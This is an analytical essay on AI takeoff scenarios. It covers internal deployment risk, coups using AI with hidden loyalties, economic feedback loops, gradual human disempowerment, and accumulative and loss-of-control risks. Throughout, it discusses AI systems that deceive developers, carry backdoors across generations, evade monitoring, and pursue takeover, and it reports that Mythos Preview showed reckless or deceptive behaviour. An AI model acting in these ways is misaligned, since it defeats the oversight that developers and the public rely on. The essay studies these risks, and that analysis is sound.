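The story rests on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, the idea that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. By 2025, researchers had seen AI systems covertly pursue misaligned goals in controlled experiments, but Stix and colleagues themselves describe these attempts as incompetent. The experiments are some evidence that AI systems will try to deceive their developers, but much weaker evidence that a system could keep up the deception for months in a company that was looking for it.

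Releasing the model to the public at the same time wouldn't remove this danger. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) criticises definitions of internal deployment that cover only systems nobody outside the company can use. A model that helps train its successor can do the same damage whether or not customers have access to it. Public release would give outsiders a chance to find the problem, but the company would still have to fix it.

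### Exclusive access in the hands of a few people

An AI system that does exactly what its users want could also be dangerous if those users are a few people inside the company. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a handful of trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next system. They might plan to seize power from the beginning, or start with ordinary company business and slowly expand their use of the system. In the past, someone who wanted to overthrow a government needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems could do much of these people's work instead.

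The value of exclusive access depends on how far ahead the group is. A group four months ahead at today's pace has a somewhat better model than everyone else, which is not enough to take over a country. A group 40 months ahead might have abilities in hacking, persuasion and planning that its opponents have never encountered. It could also have a much larger AI workforce. Davidson points out that a tenfold gain in running efficiency would increase an AI workforce from 30 million to 300 million. Stix and colleagues note that outsiders might miss all this because the company would not need to build new data centres, the sign they usually look for.

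Stix and colleagues list several ways to turn such a lead into power, citing *AI-enabled coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The group could exploit military AI systems that obey illegal orders, either because their instructions are badly written or because someone has given them hidden loyalties. It could hack automated weapons, develop new weapons in secret, or gradually turn an industrial advantage into military force. It could also paralyse the defenders before they organised.

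Hidden loyalties resemble the misaligned goals in the two-step argument, because an employee who tampers with one training run might create a backdoor that persists in every later model. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats the two dangers together because in both, whoever or whatever controls the internal research system also controls its successors. But better alignment helps only against misaligned goals. Someone planning a coup would want a perfectly obedient system, so protection against coups has to come from rules about who may give the system orders and who can see those orders.

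The coup scenario is also hypothetical. Although the plotters could make their decision inside the company, their success would depend partly on how far AI had spread outside it. Obedient military systems and automated weapons exist only if armies have already adopted AI, and an industrial advantage requires factories.

### Whether a takeover needs the outside world

A misaligned AI system faces the same problem. While it remains in the company's data centres, it controls no factories or armies, and staff can switch it off. If people reliably refused to release it, it might never get the chance to act on its goals.

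The usual reply is that the system only has to wait for people to release it. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives several reasons to doubt that they would refuse. Of these, commercial pressure requires the least from the AI system, since companies already feel it. An internal system also has some contact with the outside world through the company's staff, networks and partners. Stix and colleagues suggest that an internal system with enough resources could launch large cyberattacks without being released.

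The suspension of Fable 5 is a small test of whether people can refuse. The US government intervened three days after the release because Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the technique only unlocked routine security work that weaker public models could also do. So a government can stop a release quickly and on modest evidence. However, the US government lifted the controls after 18 days, and it acted because someone had shown it a specific problem. If a system concealed its goals, officials would have no comparable evidence to act on. The objection is therefore strongest when the warning signs are visible and takeoff is slow enough for someone to find them.

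### Rivals a few months behind

The leading company may not be far enough ahead for its internal decisions alone to determine the outcome. If a competitor has an equally good system four months later, the leader can't act unchecked for long, and the competitor's AI could help detect or resist an attack.

In a fast takeoff, though, a four-month lead becomes a larger gap in software efficiency. Suppose two companies both follow the calculation by Chan and colleagues, but one starts four months after the other. At first the leader's software is less than twice as efficient as the follower's. After about 17 months, the leader has completed nine doublings and the follower about four and a half, so the leader's software is more than 20 times as efficient. The follower will still reach the same point four months later, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop it.

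Close competition weakens the argument that the decisive events will happen inside one company more than the argument that they will happen during internal deployment. If three companies automate their research within a few months of each other, those events could happen in any of them, still out of public view. The risk of a coup falls because no group has exclusive access, but the risk of a misaligned successor may rise because three companies have to avoid building one, rather than just one company.

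Rivalry also makes each company less inclined to be careful. Davidson points out that AI companies can roughly estimate how much computing power their competitors will have, but they can't see improvements in a competitor's software. A company that would otherwise slow down might keep going because it suspects that another is about to pull ahead. He wants the most important decisions to require approval from an outside body that all the companies trust, so that each knows the others face the same limits.

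### Checks between one generation and the next

The two-step argument assumes that bad goals survive from one generation to the next. A company could prevent this by examining each system before letting it work on its successor. Suppose every generation inherits a hidden flaw, and each examination has a 20% chance of finding it. After ten generations, the company would have almost a 90% chance of having found the flaw, so more generations would make the process safer.

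That calculation holds only if the examinations are independent. If they all share a blind spot, or if the systems get better at hiding the flaw as they become more capable, the tenth examination may add almost nothing to the first. Each generation can also introduce new flaws. If the chance of introducing one that nobody detects is 5% per generation, the chance of at least one after ten generations is about 40%.

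Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports both sides. The 24-hour review was Anthropic's first before widespread internal use, and the model passed it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The review missed this behaviour, partly because long tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a test, but the monitoring caught it. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved, though not completely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

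These problems emerged in the six weeks between the first internal use and the system card. At ten times the pace, six weeks would yield about 14 months of progress at today's rate. A company that kept each new system away from research until six weeks of monitored use had passed would therefore give up more than a year of such progress every time, without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same. AI systems could shorten this delay by doing some of the monitoring faster, but the company would then have to trust the monitors as well.

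## When progress depends on chips, data and customers

An AI company can run the software loop in private because it already has the chips. If better software isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, the company also has to get more chips, data and money from other people. Progress could still speed up a great deal, but the loop would then depend on factories, power stations and customers' spending, so outsiders could see parts of it and sometimes interrupt it.

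### Three types of intelligence explosion

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops. AI can improve its own software, design better chips, or help to produce more chips. Adding the loops one at a time gives three types of intelligence explosion: software alone, software plus chip design, and all three together (the full industrial stack).

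In a software intelligence explosion, every step can happen inside the company. The company would still need electricity and perhaps some data from outside, but its suppliers would have no reason to notice anything new.

An AI system could work out a better chip design inside an AI company. Google already designs some of its own chips, though Nvidia designs most of those that AI companies use. Other firms nearly always manufacture the chips, mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC, using machines from a few suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. So at least one other firm, usually in another country, would handle a much better chip before the AI company could use it.

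The full industrial stack also requires more chips, which means new chip factories, power stations, mines and perhaps robots to build them. Hardly any of this happens inside an AI company. Governments decide on building permits, grid connections and exports, so they would be involved even without an AI policy.

Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. By these estimates, the loops that extend outside the company are more likely to sustain acceleration, although they are slower. The percentages are judgements informed by then unpublished mathematical work by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

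### How revenue turns into capability

The earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration covered only software. Cunningham and colleagues also give a version with economic loops, in which more capable AI raises output, output pays for chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Output can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. If it means revenue, the loops are already running, since a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips even if the wider economy hardly changes.

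Progress accelerates by itself if three loops together are strong enough:

software loop + training loop + research-chip loop > 1

In the formula for each loop, (C→Y) is the percentage by which output Y rises when capability C rises by 1%, and the other arrows work the same way. A is software efficiency, and N is the speed at which researchers improve it (dA/dt in the research equation). T is training chips, D is data, X is chips used in experiments, and K is chips that run AI researchers. As before, β describes how much harder new ideas become to find.

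| Loop | Strength | What happens | Steps outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | (A→C) × (C→N) / β | Better software makes AI more capable, and the AI finds further improvements | None |
| Training | (C→Y) × ((T→C) + (D→C)) | More capable AI brings in money, which buys training chips and data | Earning the money; making the chips; gathering much of the data |
| Research chips | (A→C) × (C→Y) × ((X→N) + (K→N)) / β | Better software makes AI more capable, and the money this brings in buys chips for research | Earning the money; making the chips |

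If doubling software efficiency has the same effect on research as doubling the number of AI researchers, the strength of the software loop is r. The other two loops can make up for an r below 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, the training loop 0.25 and the research-chip loop 0.1. Progress would gradually slow with the software loop alone, but the three strengths add up to 1.05, so it accelerates.

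Both economic loops include the link from capability to output. If regulation or wary customers halved the strength of that link, the two loops would fall to 0.125 and 0.05, the total would drop to 0.875, and the acceleration would stop. Outsiders could not stop it this way if the software loop were strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that even minor friction in deploying models would slow revenue, and with it the growth in computing power, if computing power remains important.

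The training loop can work without improvements in software. A company sells access to its model, buys more chips with the proceeds, trains a larger model by the same methods and sells access to that. If this loop's strength exceeded 1 by itself, progress would accelerate even if AI never did AI research.

Nobody has measured whether the total exceeds 1. Doing so requires estimating five more quantities than the software condition does, and the formula assumes that chips and data accumulate in proportion to output. The link from capability to output is especially uncertain. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with exceptions such as Anthropic, but their budgets come largely from investors betting on future revenue. A company that can persuade investors could therefore buy more chips without having many customers, and keep its best system internal. The money and chips would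 still come from outside, but the public would learn less about what the system can do.

Other outsiders can block the loop by stopping data centres from being built. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy forever, so the loops eventually depend on AI making the economy grow faster.

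*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, covers this whole loop. One part calculates how investment and research increase effective compute, another converts effective compute into automated tasks, and a third calculates how much those tasks add to output and how much of the output is reinvested in AI. The model also limits how quickly the capital stock can adjust, because chip factories, for example, take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their numerical estimate partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower.

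### How fields of research speed each other up

The condition comes from a more general theory that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set out in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They model research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

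Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes further software improvements arrive 0.8% faster and chip improvements 0.3% faster, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip improvements by 0.8% and software improvements by 0.3%. A field's growth rate rises only if its improvements arrive more than 1% faster each time it gets 1% better, so neither field could accelerate alone. But when both get 1% better, improvements in each arrive about 1.1% faster (0.8% plus 0.3%), and both growth rates rise. For a larger network of fields, the test for acceleration is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, a measure of their combined strength, exceeds 1.

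In the model, higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Ord's objection to infinite growth, that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, applies here too, so the result is better read as a very sharp acceleration over that period.

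The 5% figure is the most surprising part because it suggests that AI may not have to take over most of the economy before the slower loops start to matter. Bottlenecks don't change the conclusion if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough, but whether it will is an open question.

Research may also be hard to divide among a huge number of workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in the past, a shortage of research inputs usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them in parallel. If automation multiplies those inputs very quickly, that difficulty could become the main limit. Economists estimate the strength of the feedback loops from historical growth rates, so their estimates would then overstate the acceleration.

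### The case that ordinary jobs matter more than research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI will change the world mainly by doing research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue against this view, which they find in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls their claim "big-if-true" because many people expect an intelligence explosion first and an industrial explosion afterwards.

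Erdil and Barnett first argue that most economic growth comes from sources other than research. US labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly 20%, to public and private research combined. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that could do both kinds of work would create most of its value outside research. The larger economy could reinvest its output, and growth might become ten times as fast as today or faster. If growth rose from 3% to 30% a year, output would double in under three years.

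The economists Trammell and Korinek give this argument some support. In their review of the economics of full automation, automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines can then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5, an early-2025 model, classify tasks in 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required either physical presence or complex use of computers. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over many jobs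 that are more routine.

They therefore expect takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", with several waves of automation that displace workers across many industries before any explosive growth. The public would know AI was changing the world well before the most dramatic effects, and opinion would shift accordingly. But one of them writes in a comment on the essay's LessWrong copy that AI will in the long run match or exceed people in virtually every kind of work.

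The best reply is that AI research differs from most research because nearly all of it happens on computers and researchers can often check results quickly. Anthropic already has AI write most of its code. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. This evidence fits AI research being automated first better than it fits the order Erdil and Barnett predict, but writing code is only part of research, and firms may be slow to use abilities that AI already has.

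The growth figures don't show whether research will be automated before other work, either. Research could contribute a small share of AI's total economic value and still be the first thing an AI company automates. Erdil and Barnett say that firms have less reason to invest in research because others capture most of the benefit. But an AI company that keeps its improvements secret captures much more of that benefit.

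Their case then rests mostly on the shortage of computing power for experiments. If AI labour can replace experiments only as easily as machines replace workers in US manufacturing, they calculate that a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. They concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, that the evidence is poor, and that AI research might be an exception. If it isn't, a company could automate its own research early and still have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply chips.

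### A narrow acceleration inside the company

Erdil and Barnett assume that an AI able to take over research could do most other jobs too. Cunningham and colleagues allow for one that can't. Their model separates narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy but don't feed back into software research. In the version without economic loops, AI software can therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a builder improves slowly.

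Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each software improvement carries over to them, and on whether that share shrinks as software gets better. For example, software with a total loop strength of 1.2 is accelerating. But if every 1% improvement in software reduces the carry-over by 0.3%, subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so progress in broad capabilities slows even as software research speeds up. This could happen if scaling up training is enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but other work needs data that nobody has collected.

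Such an acceleration could look enormous from inside the company. Training costs would fall faster each month, and AI systems would solve research problems that had occupied whole teams. Outsiders might see better results in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but little change in the economy, so anyone relying on GDP or employment to detect a takeoff would miss it.

A narrow acceleration would also bring in less revenue, so unless investors provided more money, it would have to run mainly on chips the company already had. The risk might therefore stay inside the company after all. An AI that was good only at AI research might not be able to take over anything, unless it discovered a method that also improved its other abilities. Software security is another worry. It is easy to check whether an attack worked, so AI might become very good at hacking long before it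 was much use to most employers.

### What outsiders would see, and how early

A slow takeoff can still be quick by historical standards. On the slow view Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, the world would become unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. Erdil and Barnett say AI could take several years or even decades to take over people's jobs.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a constant share of the total would need almost two years to get ten times as much computing power. If its next big advance required that increase, the company could not make the advance during a few months of secret internal use, however many AI researchers it had.

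During those two years, the company would have to order chips, find electricity and either sell its models or convince investors that it soon would. Chipmakers, power companies, local councils and several governments would all know about parts of the expansion, and some could delay it. The gap between the company's internal and public systems would also stay smaller than in a fast takeoff, so customers and outside researchers would have a reasonable chance of discovering the same faults as the company's own staff.

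The risk would also be spread more widely. Several companies would have comparable systems, and businesses and governments would run many copies of them. The full industrial loop would put AI in charge of factories, and armies might adopt it over the same years. Catastrophe would then be more likely to begin in external deployment. The point of no return could come there too, as people handed over more of the work to AI and found it harder to take back.

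A data centre under construction shows how much computing power a company will have, but not which goals its AI systems will pursue. Governments might also mistake these signs for an ordinary investment boom. More chips would also allow more experiments, so a software loop that had stalled for lack of computing power could restart a few years later with far more of it. AI progress would then accelerate quickly inside one company after years of visible construction.

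## How wide adoption could erode human influence

In a slow takeoff, businesses, governments and households would use AI for years while it was still improving. People could lose control during those years even if no AI system tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could remove that need.

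People keep institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly by being necessary. An economy needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people who will repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on people matters more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Governments have seized property and committed genocide, but even the worst relied on human beings, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

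In this argument, competition drives the loss of human influence. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its rivals would otherwise undercut it, and a government automates its army because other governments are doing so. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked, so the argument doesn't require scheming AI, meaning AI that hides its real goals from the people overseeing it. Because competition is the cause, the argument doesn't require one leading company either, and fifty equally good suppliers might make things worse.

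### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed at about 60% for over a century. People therefore do most of the buying and much of the producing. Most consumers have money to spend because someone pays them to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs the machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there will be far fewer jobs to move to.

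Once AI is good enough, employers have several reasons to prefer it to people. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employing a person also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. If students and firms expect AI to take over a profession, they stop paying for the training, and skilled people become scarce before AI is ready to replace them.

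People might get no warning from wages. Kulveit and colleagues adapt a simplified model from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The early rise presumably happens because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

People could become relatively disempowered, richer than today but in control of a shrinking share of the economy. They could also become absolutely disempowered, struggling to meet basic needs while total output booms, if AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes grew by 5% a year and the prices of land and energy by 10%, an average income would buy half as much of both after 15 years.

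### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, stories and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, calls this a great point. It argues that culture has been limited to forms that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would end once AI made human labour obsolete.

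AI systems can already write stories, choose what people see and keep them company. They offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from anyone else, so people have good reasons to use them. As AI systems also become an audience for culture, ideas could spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not those ideas benefit people.

This has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but a more harmful pattern could spread the same way.

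AI could also change culture faster than people can adapt. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than that. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and distribute it more widely, but have little influence within the states where they live.

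*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, examines the same problem at the level of the individual. Deferring to an AI system can be harmless, but it becomes disempowering if it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't authentically their own. Competition could also spread such disempowerment, because teams of people and AI might win work from human-only teams even if the mixed teams' output expressed values that people alone would not have chosen.

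### The state, and a worked case

A state depends on its citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and on most of them obeying the law voluntarily. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more inclusive. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order. AI could replace many officials and much of the security forces, and it could draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to follow. Governments would find this attractive because AI is cheap, rival states would be doing the same, and an AI system under their control wouldn't take bribes or form a faction.

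Taxes show how the change might happen. Suppose a country has an output of 1,000 billion dollars, of which 60% goes to wages. AI-run firms then triple the output, but the share going to wages falls to 10%. The tax rates stay the same. (The figures are invented to show the mechanism.)

| Billions of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,700 |
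| Tax on wages at 30% | 180 | 90 |
| Tax on profits at 20% | 80 | 540 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 630 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government pays its citizens the 300 billion they have lost in wages and still has 330 billion left, more than its entire former budget. Few people would object at this stage.

But the citizens have lost much of their bargaining power. Before, a strike by half the workforce would have cost the government at least 35% of its revenue. Now it would cost about 7%, and the AI-run firms would keep operating. Households also get half their pre-tax income from a payment that the government can change. The state has solved an economic problem, but people now depend more on the state continuing to serve them, and it has less need to do so. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

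AI-run firms provide 86% of the government's revenue. If they ask for cheaper electricity or looser rules, ministers have strong reasons to agree. The firms can also spend their profits on lobbying and on influencing public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Then a neighbouring country halves its tax on profits, and the government does the same to keep the firms from leaving. Its revenue drops to 360 billion, so it halves the payments to citizens to protect the rest of its budget.

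The citizens could vote the government out, but its successor would face the same neighbour. Its AI advisers might again forecast that higher taxes would drive the firms away, and that forecast could be honest. Protests would also be less effective than they used to be, especially if the police used AI to predict and prevent unrest.

Other remedies also reduce one risk while adding to another. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they can read and say. Giving voters more direct control over the government could increase the incentive to manipulate them.

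The best historical evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Their governments need less cooperation from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, so an automated state might be even less responsive to its citizens. Apart from this example, much of the paper is theoretical. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, the LessWrong post that presented it, wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

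Kulveit and colleagues think the process could lead to human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well and institutions that no longer need people might stop providing them. People could also end up comfortable but without influence. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that some versions might look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day willingly hand the future to AI. The worry is that people would instead hand over control without meaning to. Whether permanent but comfortable powerlessness is a catastrophe depends partly on values.

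### Whether people would notice and resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition. In both accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies organise against changes that hurt them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

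Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections could soften the effects of job losses, and that China's government could control how AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, but it would not be global if even a few countries kept people in important roles.

Disempowerment might not feel like a loss. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a financial firm beats its competitors with AI traders and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Both succeed, so others copy them. Later, a company board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. Some people would also defend AI because their jobs or investments depended on it. Jedlička expects such a group to form and to clash with those who lose out.

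Timing may matter most here, because workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, when wages might still be rising and the harm would be hard to see. The machine-breakers did see the harm, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of their revolts was often short-lived. Countries that restricted AI could also fall behind those that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps unless countries adopt them together.

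Still, Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility. Public resistance could slow AI down, and several countries could take different paths, which makes gradual disempowerment less certain. The transition still might not be safe, because resistance could also do damage. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come partly from how people react to the expected arrival of very powerful AI.

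### Owners, voters and AI advisers

Another objection is that people would keep formal control. Shareholders would own the AI-run firms, and voters would choose the governments that tax those firms. Even without wages, people could live on dividends and public payments and direct the economy through what they bought.

Owning capital may not be enough for humans to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The post *Nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines a favourable slow takeoff in which the Earth is a protected zone and something like property rights survives, but AI systems trade through arrangements that people are too slow to join. Its author still expects, with moderate confidence, that ordinary humans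 and most of their interests would die out within decades.

The decline of the aristocracy is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for extinction, because many aristocrats lost influence but remained rich. But ownership would protect only people with assets. If a few thousand shareholders kept control while everyone else lived on payments the shareholders could cancel, humanity as a whole would have lost most of its influence.

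Officials can also keep their formal authority but lose actual control. A minister who can't understand the AI systems that run the tax office can order a change but can't tell whether it will work. The minister could ask another AI system, but would then be relying on that one.

Perhaps the most promising objection, which 80,000 Hours lists, is that if humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, advanced AI could help it avoid this one. An honest AI adviser could have warned the citizens in the worked case, before they accepted the payments, that they were about to lose their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the speed of AI-run institutions.

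Aligning each AI system with its user solves only part of the problem, though, because good advice doesn't remove competition. AI advisers might correctly tell every company that it will lose customers unless it automates, even though all of them would be better off if none did. The advisers would need to help their users reach and enforce an agreement. AI might be very good at this, but governments and companies would have to want an agreement while each still hoped to gain from being ahead.

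### Whether it needs a slow takeoff

Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that advances without sudden jumps, which suggests a slow takeoff. But *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual", like "slow takeoff", means slow only compared with the standard sudden scenario. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

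Gradual disempowerment requires AI good enough to replace people and enough time for institutions to replace them. A fast takeoff could produce such AI within months. If the AI stayed under human control and its developer then sold it, employers everywhere could soon buy a substitute far better than their staff. Davidson expects impact takeoff to lag behind capabilities takeoff, so institutions might still take years to adopt it. But they would be under more pressure to adopt it than in a slow takeoff, and people would have had less time to adjust.

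A slow takeoff would make gradual disempowerment a larger share of the total risk, mainly because a fast one could bring other catastrophes first. Suppose gradual disempowerment has a 20% chance of happening in any world that has avoided a sudden catastrophe, whatever the takeoff speed. If a fast takeoff brings a 30% chance of sudden catastrophe, gradual disempowerment adds 14 percentage points and accounts for about a third of the total risk. If a slow takeoff brings only a 5% chance of sudden catastrophe, gradual disempowerment adds 19 points and accounts for about four fifths of the total.

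In reality, the 20% would probably depend on speed too. A slower takeoff gives people longer to notice a problem and change course, but also longer to become dependent on AI while everything seems to be going well, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### A gradual loss of control inside AI research

People could also gradually lose control of AI inside AI companies. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, models the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI. It divides this labour into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and cooperative work also accidentally produces some uncooperative behaviour. Developers detect some of this behaviour through monitoring and fix some of what they find.

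In the central estimate, uncooperative work begins at 5% of the total and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, since halving the rate of accidents would bring the share just below 10%. In the model, oversight keeps up or falls behind over a long period, with no single moment at which people hand over control.

The model measures progress by the growth of AI labour rather than by calendar time. Among the simulated futures in which the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the median one passes 20% when AI contributes about ten times as much to AI research as people do. At EleutherAI's assumed rate of 2.4 doublings a year, that is about 1.4 years after AI and human contributions are equal. If AI labour grew five times as fast, this would take a little over three months. EleutherAI calls the dynamics "indifferent to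 takeoff speed" because a faster takeoff only shortens the time they take.

This follows from the model's assumption that companies replace their AI models and fix known faults at a rate tied to the growth of AI labour. If people had to investigate each fault and approve each fix at human speed, fixes would fall further behind in a faster takeoff, and the outcome would be worse. EleutherAI acknowledges that human-paced steps could stop model replacement from speeding up with AI labour, and that several important inputs are based only on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments.

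The model covers only AI research, not gradual disempowerment across society. But it weakens the case for linking gradual risk with external deployment, because the gradual change it describes happens inside a company, in the systems used to build their successors.

### Slow damage followed by collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes AI existential risks by how the catastrophe comes about. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that causes extinction or permanently cripples humanity. An accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

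Accumulative risk, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes it, starts with problems usually classed as social or ethical, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A society might survive any one of these alone. Suppose someone circulates a fake video of a banker admitting that a large bank is insolvent. In a country with trusted newspapers and a capable government, the panic might be over in a day. After years of fake videos, cyberattacks and unemployment, the same video could start a run on every bank, and the government might be too weak or too distrusted to stop it.

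In Kasirzadeh's account, institutions become fragile, and the final disaster may be as sudden as a decisive one. Someone looking only at the last day could mistake the trigger for the cause, but the point of no return would have come earlier, when society became too fragile to survive an ordinary shock. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a collapse. In the milder versions that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, public services improve and the economy grows while people lose influence.

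Accumulative risk doesn't require superintelligence or a software intelligence explosion, because damage can build up from weaker systems in wide use. A slow takeoff leaves more time for damage to accumulate, but also more time for societies to repair it. Whether they repair it faster than it builds up is an empirical question that Kasirzadeh's distinction can't resolve.

### How wide use can prepare a sudden loss of control

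Wide adoption could also make a sudden catastrophe easier. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They expect economic and military competition to lead to this state. Even organisations that are careful at first gain by giving AI access to more tools, letting it act with less approval and using it in more sensitive places.

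For example, an electricity company might first use an AI system to forecast demand. The forecasts are good, so the company lets the system recommend which power stations to run. A few years later, the system operates them directly because people respond too slowly. By then, the company has let go of the engineers who could run the network by hand. Each step may be reasonable, but together they mean that either a serious fault in the system or switching it off could cut off the power.

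The fault might be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, an error by a system that has no unintended goals. In their trivial example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models explained the word "distribute" when asked about one very rare string of characters. A similar error could be much more serious in a system that controlled critical infrastructure, particularly if thousands of organisations used copies of the same model.

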